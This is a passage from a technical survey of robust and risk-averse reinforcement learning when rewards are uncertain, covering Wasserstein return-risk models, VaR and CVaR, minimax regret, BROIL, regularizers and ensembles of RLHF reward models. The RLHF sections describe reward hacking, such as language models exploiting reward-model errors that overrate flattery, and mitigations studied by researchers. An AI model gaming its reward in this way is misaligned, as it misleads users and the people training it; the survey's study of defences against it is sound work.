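For the shop with α = 10%, θ = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, the solution is x = (4.5, 5.5), so 45% of orders go to A.

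Σ has to describe uncertainty about the rewards that stay fixed while the policy is in use. Suppose the shop has 100 weeks of records for each supplier, and weekly profits fluctuate with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 1 for B. The errors in the two averages then have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, as in the earlier example. If the shop built Σ from the weekly fluctuations instead, it would overstate the risk tenfold, and the best 10% VaR would appear to be −3.1 instead of 7.9. The spread of the samples is the right input only if each sample is a possible reward function, such as a draw from a Bayesian posterior.

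Estimating Σ also takes many samples. The model requires Σ to be positive definite, but with 100 state-action pairs and 100 samples the estimate never is, because some combination of rewards always appears to have no risk. A common remedy is to average the estimate with a diagonal matrix.

### The first-order algorithm

Commercial solvers such as MOSEK handle the cone program well at moderate sizes. For larger problems, Ruan and colleagues use the alternating direction linearized proximal method of multipliers (AD-LPMM). It gives each difficult part of the problem its own copy of x:

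minimize λθ · ‖x‖₂ + (1 − λ)η · s(y) − μ·z,

subject to (E − γP)x = p₀, x = y, x = z and z ≥ 0.

The algorithm lets the copies differ at first and charges for the differences. Each constraint has a multiplier, which acts as a price for violating it, and a penalty of c/2 times the squared violation. Let u and v be the multipliers for x = y and x = z. Each round has three main updates:

- **Update y.** The new y minimizes (1 − λ)η · s(y) + (c/2) · ‖y − (x + u/c)‖₂². Along the eigenvectors of Σ, this shrinks each entry of x + u/c, most strongly where the variance is large. The amount of shrinkage depends on a single unknown number, which bisection finds.
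- **Update z.** Each entry has its own formula, z_i = max(0, x_i + (μ_i + v_i)/c).
- **Update x.** An extra quadratic term cancels the interactions between the entries of x. What remains is a step to a point b that reduces the violations, followed by shrinking b to (1 − τ/max(‖b‖₂, τ)) · b, where τ = λθ/(cν) and ν is a constant that limits the step size. (The appendix misprints this formula.)

The algorithm then raises each multiplier by c times the violation, increases c, and starts the next round. It stops when all violations are small. Only z is sure to be non-negative, so it is safer to calculate the policy from z than from x.

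Ruan and colleagues give the operation counts of the updates as SA · log(1/δ) for y, where δ is the precision of the bisection, and SA each for z and x. These counts leave out some matrix multiplications. If all reward errors are correlated, converting y to the eigenvector basis of Σ takes (SA)² multiplications, or 655 million for 160 states and 160 actions. If every state can lead to every other, the x update takes about S²A, or 4 million. The stated counts are realistic when reward errors are independent and each action has few possible next states.

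After N rounds, the error is at most proportional to 1/N, so a tenfold gain in accuracy can take ten times as many rounds. A 2017 textbook by Beck proves this rate for a fixed c. Ruan and colleagues increase c because this speeds up convergence in practice, but a large c can force the copies to agree before the objective reaches its optimum. Results on a new type of problem are therefore worth checking against a standard solver on a small instance.

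The table shows average runtimes in seconds for problems with equal numbers of states and actions. The gap is the relative difference from MOSEK's optimal value.

| States and actions | MOSEK | AD-LPMM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 2.79 | Below 0.1% |
| 70 | 5.58 | 4.81 | Below 0.1% |
| 100 | 25.50 | 19.98 | 0.2% |
| 130 | 93.54 | 66.17 | Below 0.1% |
| 160 | 444.06 | 168.34 | 0.4% |

MOSEK is almost five times faster at the smallest size, but AD-LPMM is 2.6 times faster at the largest. Between these sizes, MOSEK's runtime grows 740-fold and AD-LPMM's grows 60-fold, so AD-LPMM's advantage probably keeps growing on larger problems. For problems with fewer than about 70 states and actions, there is little reason to implement a specialized algorithm.

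### Choosing the radius and the weight

Ideally, θ would be just large enough for the Wasserstein ball to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) points out that this radius shrinks too slowly with the sample size, even in moderate dimensions. In general, it shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n samples of a vector with d entries, so with 100 state-action pairs, halving the radius takes about 10³⁰ times as many samples.

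The worst-case mean requires much less. It is a valid lower bound for every policy if the estimated mean vector is within θ of the true one. The typical error in this estimate is √(trace(Σ)/n), where Σ is the covariance of a single sample and n is the number of samples.

Most users choose the radius by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) warns that some common forms of cross-validation do not guarantee consistent estimates in multivariate regression. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a radius with guaranteed coverage for one-dimensional distributions, using the largest distance that probability moves instead of the average. This radius depends on the lowest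 value of the density, which is usually unknown, and it is infinite for a Gaussian. They conclude that in practice users tune the radius and lose the coverage guarantee. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses a model to predict the radius, then restores coverage with a correction based on held-out data.

A user who mainly wants a guarantee for the finished policy can get one without certifying θ. If 29 independent reward samples were not used to choose the policy, the chance that all 29 of their returns r·x lie above the true 10% quantile is 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%. So, with 95% confidence, the return falls below the lowest of the 29 with probability at most 10%. With 500 such samples, the 39th lowest return gives the same guarantee and is usually less pessimistic. Conformal prediction uses this approach, and Long and colleagues recommend it as the default when future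 data follow the same distribution as the samples.

It helps to plot the mean and the VaR over a fine grid of λ values. The experiments below use only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the shop example, the share of orders from A drops from 100% to 36% between λ = 1 and λ = 0.75, so the coarser grid would miss most of the useful compromises.

### The two experiments

The first experiment uses randomly generated MDPs with ten states, ten actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action can lead to only a few states. The mean of each reward is drawn from a normal distribution centered at either 50 or 90, and its standard deviation from a normal distribution centered at either 3 or 18.

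The second uses a machine replacement problem from Delage and Mannor. A factory has many identical machines and decides in each of 50 states whether to repair a machine. Transitions are deterministic, rewards are independent and the discount factor is 0.8. This setting suits the model well because there is almost no randomness to average out.

In both experiments, the reward vector is Gaussian with 100 entries and the transition probabilities are known. Ruan and colleagues draw between 100 and 500 reward samples, compute a policy with each of five models, and evaluate each policy by its mean return and its VaR at 5%, 10% and 15%. They repeat this 100 times for each sample size.

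| Model | What it maximizes | Settings tried in tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Return-risk | Weighted average of worst-case mean and worst-case VaR | 5 thresholds × 5 weights |
| Chance-constrained | VaR | 5 thresholds |
| Distributionally robust | Worst-case mean | θ = 0, 2, …, 18 |
| BROIL, a Bayesian method | Weighted average of mean and CVaR | 5 weights × 3 thresholds |
| Robust | Return for the worst reward vector in a 99% confidence region | None |

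The five thresholds are multiples of one fifth of the evaluation threshold. For the 10% VaR, they are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%.

Ruan and colleagues report that the return-risk model did at least as well as the best alternative on every criterion in both experiments. The chance-constrained model did better than the distributionally robust one on VaR and worse on the mean. The robust model did poorly in most cases. They present these results in graphs of medians and ranges, without tables.

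### How much the results show

The return-risk model reduces to the chance-constrained model when λ is 0 and to the distributionally robust model when λ is 1. It should therefore perform about as well as they do when cross-validation chooses the settings, apart from selection errors. For the chance-constrained model this holds exactly, because all five of its candidates are also on the return-risk grid.

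However, the grid does not contain the tuned versions of the distributionally robust model. Ruan and colleagues choose θ in the return-risk model to produce the five thresholds, rather than tuning it freely. With a Gaussian reference and the evaluation threshold as α, θ never exceeds about 0.06. In the random MDPs, a θ this small lowers the worst-case mean by at most 1.3, while returns are well over 1,000. The typical error in the estimated mean vector is about 13 with 100 samples and 6 with 500. The return-risk model in this experiment therefore has almost no protection against errors in the mean.

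Without that protection, the objective is μ·x − (1 − λ)η · s(x). This is a chance-constrained model with (1 − λ)η standard deviations in place of η. For an evaluation threshold of 10%, the return-risk grid therefore amounts to these thresholds:

| λ | Equivalent thresholds of a chance-constrained model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% to 10% |
| 0.25 | 6% to 17% |
| 0.5 | 15% to 26% |
| 0.75 | 30% to 37% |
| 1 | 50% |

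The chance-constrained model is limited to the first row, which explains its lower mean return. If it were allowed any threshold up to 50%, it would probably match the return-risk model with one fewer parameter. The experiments thus support tuning the balance between mean and risk, but they provide little evidence about the value of Wasserstein balls.

The comparison with the robust model is also weak. For 100 Gaussian rewards, the 99% confidence region extends 11.7 standard deviations in every direction. The robust model therefore subtracts at least 11.7 · s(x) from the mean, which corresponds to a VaR threshold of about 10⁻³¹. A smaller region, chosen by cross-validation, would have made the comparison fairer.

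Ruan and colleagues' model achieves a higher VaR than BROIL, which they attribute to distributional robustness and the use of VaR. Their model may also do better because it assumes an elliptical distribution, which is correct in both experiments, while BROIL works directly with the samples. Neither experiment includes skewed or heavy-tailed rewards. In the random MDPs, nearly every pair of rewards has a correlation of about 0.89 because of how the correlations are generated, so mixing actions does little to reduce risk.

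The candidate thresholds depend on the evaluation threshold, so the model must be retuned for each VaR level. The results do not show that any one policy is best on all criteria.

### VaR or CVaR with few samples

Ruan and colleagues base their preference for VaR over CVaR on the simulated choice between two actions with heavy-tailed rewards. The better action's rewards are higher by 5% to 25% of the size of the other action's VaR. (For the CVaR test, the shift is a share of the CVaR.)

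With 1,000 samples per action and a shift of 10%, a large-sample approximation gives the following chances of choosing correctly:

| Distribution of rewards | Using the 10% VaR | Using the 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 89% | 81% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 91% | 88% |
| Gaussian | 95% | 98% |

VaR has a clear advantage when tails are heavy, but the order reverses for Gaussian rewards, the only kind in the two experiments.

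Because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile, it can also favour a dangerous choice. Suppose a third supplier, C, has a true weekly profit of 1.1 with probability 92% and −5 with probability 8%. Always ordering from C has a 10% VaR of 11, higher than that of any mix of A and B, but a 10% CVaR of −37.8. If the probability of the bad case is really 11%, the VaR drops from 11 to −50.

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, show that optimization makes this weakness worse. Earlier work had found VaR more robust than coherent measures such as CVaR, but it compared them on the same financial position. An investor who optimizes VaR looks for positions whose large losses lie just beyond the quantile, and a small error in the model can then move those losses inside it. In the problems they study, the results of optimizing VaR are not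 robust to such errors, while those of optimizing CVaR generally are. Their theorems allow almost any function of the risky quantity as a position, so they do not apply directly to the linear return r·x.

The return-risk model is less exposed to this problem because it calculates the VaR from μ and Σ. With a Gaussian reference, supplier C would have a VaR of −15.1 and the model would reject it. This figure is far from both the true VaR and the true CVaR, but it depends on the size of the loss. The same problem can arise in cross-validation if the user scores policies by the VaR of held-out samples. Where a rare error in the rewards could be disastrous, it is safer to check the CVaR and the worst held-out samples as well, although these estimates are noisy.

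### Uncertain transition probabilities

In Ruan and colleagues' extension to uncertain transitions, the user supplies N possible transition models with weights w₁, …, w_N, for example from a Bayesian posterior. Let g_i be the return-risk value of a policy under transition model i. The extended objective is

ψ · (weighted average of the g_i) + (1 − ψ) · (CVaR of the g_i),

where ψ lies between 0 and 1.

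The difficulty is that the same policy π produces a different occupancy vector x_i under each transition model. The vectors must satisfy

x_i(s, a) = π(s, a) · Σ x_i(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

This multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is not convex. If π is deterministic, each π(s, a) is 0 or 1, and linear inequalities can replace the product:

- x_i(s, a) ≤ M_i · π(s, a), and
- x_i(s, a) ≥ Σ x_i(s, a′) − M_i · (1 − π(s, a)).

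Each x_i is scaled by the weight w_i, so its entries sum to at most M_i = w_i/(1 − γ). If π(s, a) is 0, the first inequality makes x_i(s, a) zero. If π(s, a) is 1, the second assigns all visits to state s to action a. For values in between, the inequalities would allow occupancy vectors from different policies, so the method requires deterministic policies.

The result is a mixed-integer second-order cone program. With ten states, ten actions and 100 transition models, it has 100 binary variables, about 10,000 continuous ones and 10¹⁰ possible policies. Solvers can rule out many policies without checking each one, but the worst-case runtime grows exponentially. Ruan and colleagues report no experiments with this extension, and AD-LPMM does not handle binary variables.

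They argue that deterministic policies can be preferable anyway, for example in medicine, where choosing treatments at random may be unacceptable. But ruling out random choices loses the benefit of hedging. For the shop with α = 10%, θ = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, the best mix of suppliers has an objective value of 8.52, compared with 8.28 for always ordering from A and 8.16 for B.

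## Other ways to guard against a wrong reward

The return-risk model requires a mean vector, a covariance matrix and a rough shape for the reward distribution. Some users know less, such as upper and lower limits on each reward. Others know more, such as a sample of complete reward functions inferred from an expert's behaviour. The main alternatives differ in what the user supplies and what the resulting policy guarantees:

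| Method | What the user supplies | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | A set of possible reward functions | A minimum average return for every reward function in the set |
| Minimax regret | A set of possible reward functions | A limit on how much better any other policy could do |
| BROIL | A probability distribution over reward functions | The best weighted average of mean and CVaR under that distribution |
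| Reward-robust MDP | An estimated reward function and a radius | A minimum average return for every reward function within the radius |
| Policy regularizer | An estimated reward function, a reference policy and a penalty strength | A minimum average return for a limited set of changes to the rewards |
| Correlated proxy | An approximate reward function, a reference policy and a correlation | A minimum improvement over the reference policy |

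All of these methods average over luck within an episode and deal only with uncertainty about r·x.

### Three rules that disagree

Suppose a delivery robot can take the road, a path beside a lawn, or a shortcut across the lawn. Its designers have three candidate reward functions. The first heavily penalizes driving on the lawn, because it is newly sown and would be seriously damaged. The second rewards only speed. The third also rewards speed but penalizes taking the path, because people there dislike the robot. The table shows the average return of each route, with the probability of each candidate in brackets.

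| Route | Newly sown (5%) | Only speed (50%) | Speed and walkers (45%) | Worst case | Largest regret | CVaR, α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| Path | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | **2** | 5.25 |
| Lawn | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | **6** |

The worst-case rule selects the road, because its lowest return is higher than that of the other two routes. Regret is the gap between a route's return and the best return under the same reward function. Minimax regret selects the path, because its regret is never more than 2 and each of the other routes has a larger maximum regret. The CVaR rule averages each route's return over the worst 20% of the probability. It selects the lawn, whose average of (5% × 0 + 15% × 8) / 20% = 6 is the highest of the three.

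Only the CVaR rule uses the probabilities, and its choice is sensitive to them. If the chance of a newly sown lawn rises above 8%, the path has the best CVaR, and if it rises above 13%, the road does.

The worst-case rule has a different weakness, which is that subtracting the same constant from every return in one column can change its choice. If every return in the last column were 10 lower, the worst case would always be in that column, and the rule would choose the lawn despite the possible damage. Regret would not change, because the differences between routes would stay the same. This is an advantage of regret when the rewards come from comparisons, since people who only say which of two outcomes they prefer reveal nothing about such constants.

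Regret, however, depends on which options are available. If a drone could earn 9 when the lawn is newly sown and 0 otherwise, the largest regret would be 5 for the road, 6 for the path, 9 for the lawn and 8 for the drone. Adding the drone would change the minimax regret choice from the path to the road, even though the drone itself would not be chosen.

### Minimax regret and asking the right questions

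Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to whole policies. For an occupancy vector x and a reward vector r,

regret(x, r) = (max over x′ of r·x′) − r·x.

One approach chooses the policy that minimizes the largest regret over all reward functions r in a set defined by linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on each reward. If this minimum is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ on average, whichever reward function in the set is correct.

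Randomizing can lower this bound. In the robot example, taking the path with probability 80% and the lawn with probability 20% reduces the largest regret from 2 to 1.6.

The computation is a linear program that has the constraint r·x′ − r·x ≤ δ for every combination of reward vector and rival policy. Because there are infinitely many combinations, Regan and Boutilier start with a few, solve the program, find the combination whose constraint the solution violates most, and add it. They repeat this until the solution violates no constraint. The search is the slow part because it needs a binary variable for every state-action pair. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) tries to speed up the computation by listing the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function.

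Regan and Boutilier also test a faster search that doesn't require these variables to be binary. Its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. But this method gives a lower bound on the minimax regret, so the guarantee requires calculating the final policy's largest regret exactly.

If δ is too large, the user can narrow the set by answering questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" The program picks a pair (s, a) that the current policy or its strongest rival uses often and whose reward still has a wide range, then sets b to the middle of that range. In the robot example, learning that the lawn is not newly sown brings the regret of the lawn route to zero, so there is no need to find out whether walkers mind the robot.

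In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The remaining ranges had 68% of their original total length, so most of the uncertainty did not affect the decision. In a computing-resource allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the pairs. Questions chosen by the same method but with worst-case policies covered 68% of the pairs.

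Later work extends minimax regret to other kinds of uncertainty. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) applies it to problems that end at a goal and have uncertain costs and transition probabilities. Its algorithm is exact if the uncertainties are independent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses minimax regret to stop an agent from learning a goal that matches the intended one only during training. It argues that maximizing the worst-case average return does not reliably prevent this.

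### BROIL: learning the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, and earlier methods mostly planned for either the average or the worst of them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced BROIL as a compromise. It takes N reward vectors r₁, …, r_N sampled from a Bayesian posterior and chooses x and a threshold z to maximize

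λ · (1/N) Σ r_i·x + (1 − λ) · ( z − (1/(αN)) Σ max(z − r_i·x, 0) ).

The second bracket is the definition of CVaR applied to the samples. The whole problem is a linear program, and the posterior can have any shape. According to Brown and colleagues, problems with thousands of states take a few hundred seconds to solve on a laptop.

The first test is a machine replacement problem with four states, 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 1%. Doing nothing is cheapest on average but carries a small risk of very high costs, and this risk grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts, while with λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always in the fourth. The CVaR at α = 1% depends on only the worst 20 of the 2,000 samples, so the λ = 0 policy may change noticeably if the reward functions are resampled.

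BROIL can also measure performance relative to the expert, by replacing r_i·x with r_i·x − r_i·x_E, where x_E is the expert's occupancy vector. The second test shows how much this matters. In a grid of red and white cells, an agent sees one demonstration, in which the expert uses only white cells, and then has to find its way from a part of the grid that the demonstration did not cover.

With λ = 0, the version that uses absolute returns takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may also carry a large penalty and a shorter route limits the total. The version that measures returns relative to the expert's avoids red cells, because the expert would share any penalty for white cells but not the penalty for a red one.

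BROIL's result depends on the quality of its posterior. The posterior in the second test assumes that the expert is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and that the reward depends only on the colours. If the expert was avoiding something other than a colour, no sampled reward function includes it. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, and that inferring the posterior usually means solving an MDP many times, which is difficult in complex tasks. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaced the linear program with gradient steps, so that the method also works with continuous states and actions and unknown transition probabilities.

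### Uncertainty sets that link states

Many robust methods give each state its own set of possible rewards, which makes step-by-step computation possible but means the worst case can occur in every state at once. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the total error across all states and actions. With a Euclidean radius θ, the penalty on the visit frequencies x is θ · ‖x‖₂, the same as for a Wasserstein ball.

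Linking the states can greatly change the penalty. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the radius is 0.1 and policies are deterministic. One policy stays in a single state, for a total of 10 discounted visits. Another spreads its time evenly over 100 states, with 0.1 discounted visits to each. If each state has a separate set of radius 0.1, both policies have a penalty of 1. With one linked set of the same radius, the first policy's penalty is still 1, but the second's is only 0.1.

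The lower penalty is justified only if the errors are not all in the same direction. If a faulty sensor overstates every reward by 0.1, the spread-out policy loses 1, and the linked set is too small to include this case.

Ordinary robust value iteration does not work with linked sets. Gadot and colleagues prove that it instead solves the problem for the smallest collection of separate sets that contains the linked set, so the policy is again too cautious. Their algorithm calculates the worst reward function for the current policy, improves the policy slightly against it, and repeats. After k rounds, the gap to the best policy is at most proportional to 1/k.

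In a small test problem, they drew 1,000 reward functions from a correlated Gaussian distribution that was not given to the algorithms. The linked set achieved a better CVaR at α = 5% than separate sets and was less sensitive to the choice of radius. They also trained agents on two simulated control tasks, Mountain Car and Ant, and then changed the region where agents receive a penalty. When the change was large, their method did better than both standard training and training on randomly varied rewards.

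### When a regularizer acts as an adversary

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a regularizer that keeps the policy π close to a reference policy π₀. A common choice subtracts κ · log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) from each reward, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The average penalty is κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this is equivalent to playing against an imagined adversary who subtracts an amount Δ(s, a) from each reward. In every state, the adversary must satisfy

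Σ π₀(a|s) · exp(Δ(s, a)/κ) ≤ 1, with the sum over all actions a.

For any such Δ, Jensen's inequality gives

0 ≥ log Σ π₀ · exp(Δ/κ) ≥ Σ π · (Δ/κ − log(π/π₀)).

The average loss Σ πΔ is therefore at most κ times the divergence. The regularized objective already subtracts this amount, so the policy's true average return is at least its regularized value for every change of rewards that meets the condition. The worst such change is Δ = κ · log(π/π₀).

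The shop in the earlier example chooses between suppliers A and B, with weekly profits of 1 and 0.9. If π₀ is an even split and κ = 0.1, the best regularized policy orders from A 73% of the time. The adversary lowers A's profit by 0.038 and raises B's by 0.062, so both become 0.962, which is also the guaranteed average profit.

The adversary must raise B's profit because the condition limits all the changes in a state together. The guarantee therefore does not cover the case where every reward in a state is too high. If both profits are really 0.1 lower, the shop earns only 0.873. In a state with one action, the condition allows no decrease. An agent could therefore be drawn to a state whose rewards are all overestimated, and the regularizer would not account for the error. Penalizing changes in the whole occupancy vector, as some algorithms do, also protects against errors that affect entire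 states.

Entropy regularization rewards a policy directly for being random, without using a reference policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) showed that this is equivalent to optimizing for the worst case over a certain class of reward functions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that it also protects against some changes in the transition probabilities.

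But the reward guarantee covers only rewards that are higher than expected, because without π₀ the condition becomes Σ exp(Δ/κ) ≤ 1, which only negative values of Δ can meet if there are several actions. For the shop, the entropy-regularized value is 1.031, more than either supplier pays. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the same policy also maximizes the objective with an even split as π₀, so it does have the guarantee of 0.962. That is the figure to use when stating what an entropy-regularized policy guarantees.

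### Reward models for language models

The largest current use of learned rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength κ for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the reward model has errors, training can exploit them to raise the score without improving the responses, which is known as reward hacking.

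Some risk-averse training methods do not guard against a wrong reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) apply CVaR to the scores of sampled responses, which reduces the number of low-scoring responses. But if the reward model scores flattery too highly, flattering responses score well even in the worst cases, so CVaR does not discourage them.

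Researchers often train several reward models and combine their scores to protect against errors in the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two common rules for combining them. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) likewise includes uncertainty about the reward in training, and estimates it from several reward models or by prompting a language model.

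Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are versions of the entropic risk measure. If the score R of a response is uncertain, the pessimistic score is

−κ · log E[exp(−R/κ)],

which is the ERM of R at β = 1/κ. The mean and the lowest score are its two limits. The mean minus the variance/(2κ) is its small-β approximation, which is exact for Gaussian scores.

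Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1, and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64:

| κ | ERM | Mean minus variance/(2κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At κ = 0.1, the variance rule gives a result far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small groups of models, because the exact ERM is sensitive to single low scores. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

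The same κ is used for the penalty and the pessimism, but only for simplicity. A Bayesian argument leads to the opposite rule, in which uncertainty raises the score. Pessimism is therefore a choice to guard against reward hacking and does not follow from uncertainty alone.

Applying these rules to each response separately has the same drawback as using separate uncertainty sets for each state. Suppose one reward model gives scores of 1 and 0 to the responses to two prompts, and another gives 0 and 1. Taking the lowest score for each response gives an average of 0, although the average is 0.5 under either model. BROIL avoids this by calculating the average return under each reward function before measuring risk. No combination rule helps if all the reward models share the same error.

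### Proxies with a known correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe the error differently. They assume that the available reward, the proxy, has a known correlation with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They then maximize the average return under the worst reward function with that correlation.

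Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' normalized occupancy vectors. The true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²).

This bound is positive only if χ² is below m²/(1 − c²). Since χ² is always at least m², for m = 1 and c = 0.4 it must be at least 1 but below 1.19, which leaves little room for changes that do not directly raise the proxy reward. For m = 1 and c = 0.9, the upper limit is 5.26.

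Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a small watering game and RLHF, with five random seeds each. It had a better worst-case return than an earlier method that penalizes χ² alone. Part of this advantage came from more accurate estimates of the visit frequencies, which also improved the earlier method. In the RLHF test, a language model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward and one with 8 billion provided the true reward. There, the method also beat a group of reward models, which improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

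The bound does not apply if the new policy goes where the reference policy never goes, because the correlation does not constrain rewards there. Liu and colleagues exclude such episodes from the worst-case returns and report separately how often they occur. The user also has to supply c, which is hard to know when the true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues chose values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several and comparing worst-case returns, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists.

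### Planning with reward ambiguity sets

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, add ambiguity sets to Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state. Each state-action pair has its own sets of reward distributions and transition probabilities, and the search uses the worst of each. The error of the estimated value falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, as in ordinary tree search. In tests on a gambling problem and on Frozen Lake, a small grid game with slippery ice, the method performed better than ordinary tree search when the simulator was wrong.

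Reward sets that are Wasserstein balls of equal radius usually don't affect the plan, for the same reason that a single ball based on the largest error doesn't. The user therefore has to give less certain rewards a larger radius.

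## Handling bad luck and an uncertain model together

The methods for total rewards assume that the rewards are known, and the methods for uncertain rewards average over luck, so each misses a risk that the other covers. Suppose the port again opens with probability 0.1 after each day, and the ship's owner can choose between three contracts:

- Contract A costs 1 on arrival and 0.2 per day.
- Contract B costs a flat 3.
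- Contract C costs 0.2 per day plus an arrival charge that the owner does not know. It is either 0 or 2, with equal chances, and is the same on every voyage.

| Contract | Mean return if C's charge is 0 | Mean return if it is 2 | Standard deviation from luck | ERM using the average charge | ERM of both uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 | 1.90 | −3.68 | −3.68 |
| B | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
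| C | −2 | −4 | 1.90 | −3.68 | −3.80 |

The ERM values are for β = 0.25. Only the last column ranks all three contracts. A method that uses only the average return r·x cannot distinguish A from B, although A costs far more than B when the port stays closed for a month. A method for total rewards that uses the average charge of 1 cannot distinguish A from C, although over a thousand voyages A costs close to 3 per voyage and C costs close to either 2 or 4.

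### One risk measure for both

Soft-robust methods start from a probability distribution over transition models P, such as a Bayesian posterior, and maximize ψ[E[X | P]], where X is the return and ψ is a risk measure. They guard against a wrong model but average over the luck within each model. Hau and colleagues propose RASR, short for "risk-averse soft-robust", which instead maximizes ψ[X], with either the ERM or the EVaR as ψ. This accounts for the randomness in X from both model uncertainty and luck within each model. RASR takes the rewards as known, but the idea also works for uncertain rewards, as the last column of the table shows.

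The ERM's tower property separates the two kinds of uncertainty. An inner ERM measures the risk from bad luck under a given model, and an outer ERM measures the risk from not knowing which model is right. For contract C, with the charge in place of P, the inner values are −2.68 and −4.68, and the outer ERM of these is −3.80.

EVaR does not separate in this way. At α = 20%, the EVaR of contract C is −8.88, but applying EVaR first to luck and then to the charge gives −9.68.

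The worst-case form of the two measures explains the difference. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) writes the ERM as the lowest value of a mean plus a penalty that an imagined adversary can reach by changing the distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the original, divided by β. The divergence for model and luck together is the divergence for the model plus the average divergence for luck given the model, so one can apply the two parts of the penalty in two stages.

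EVaR instead limits the total divergence, to 1.61 at α = 20%. The adversary has to divide this total between the charge and the port. Making the charge of 2 certain uses log 2 = 0.69, which leaves 0.92 for bad luck at the port. Applying EVaR twice gives the adversary the full 1.61 at each stage, so the result is too pessimistic. The EVaR of the whole return can still be computed from ERM problems, with the same search over β as before.

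### A model redrawn at every step or fixed for the episode

Hau and colleagues assume that a new transition model is drawn independently at every step. The next state then follows the average transition probabilities, whatever happened earlier, so the process is an ordinary MDP with the average model. They prove that every Markov policy has the same ERM and EVaR under the uncertain model as under the average one. The whole distribution of the return is the same, so the result holds for any law-invariant risk measure.

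This makes RASR easy to solve, but the spread of the candidate models then has no effect. Redrawing the model at each step is usually the wrong assumption when the model is estimated from limited data, because the estimation error stays the same from step to step. Hau and colleagues chose redrawn models because they are easier to optimize, and left fixed models to future work.

The table shows how much the assumption matters for a ship that always waits, again at β = 0.25. In the first row, the daily fee is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chances. In the second, the fee is 0.2 and the port's daily chance of opening is 5% or 15%.

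| Uncertain quantity | ERM using its average | ERM if redrawn daily | ERM if fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | −2.68 | −2.70 | −3.61 |
| Chance of opening | −2.68 | −2.68 | −12.19 |

Errors that are redrawn each day mostly cancel over a long wait, while fixed errors add up. A redrawn fee still has a small effect because the owner bears an extra risk every day. Replacing each reward with its ERM accounts for this effect, and here it changes the reward from −0.2 to −0.20125.

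For infinite horizons, the RASR paper states that the transition function is the same at all times. Taken literally, this describes a fixed model, for which the reduction to the average model fails. The intended assumption is presumably that the distribution of the model stays the same.

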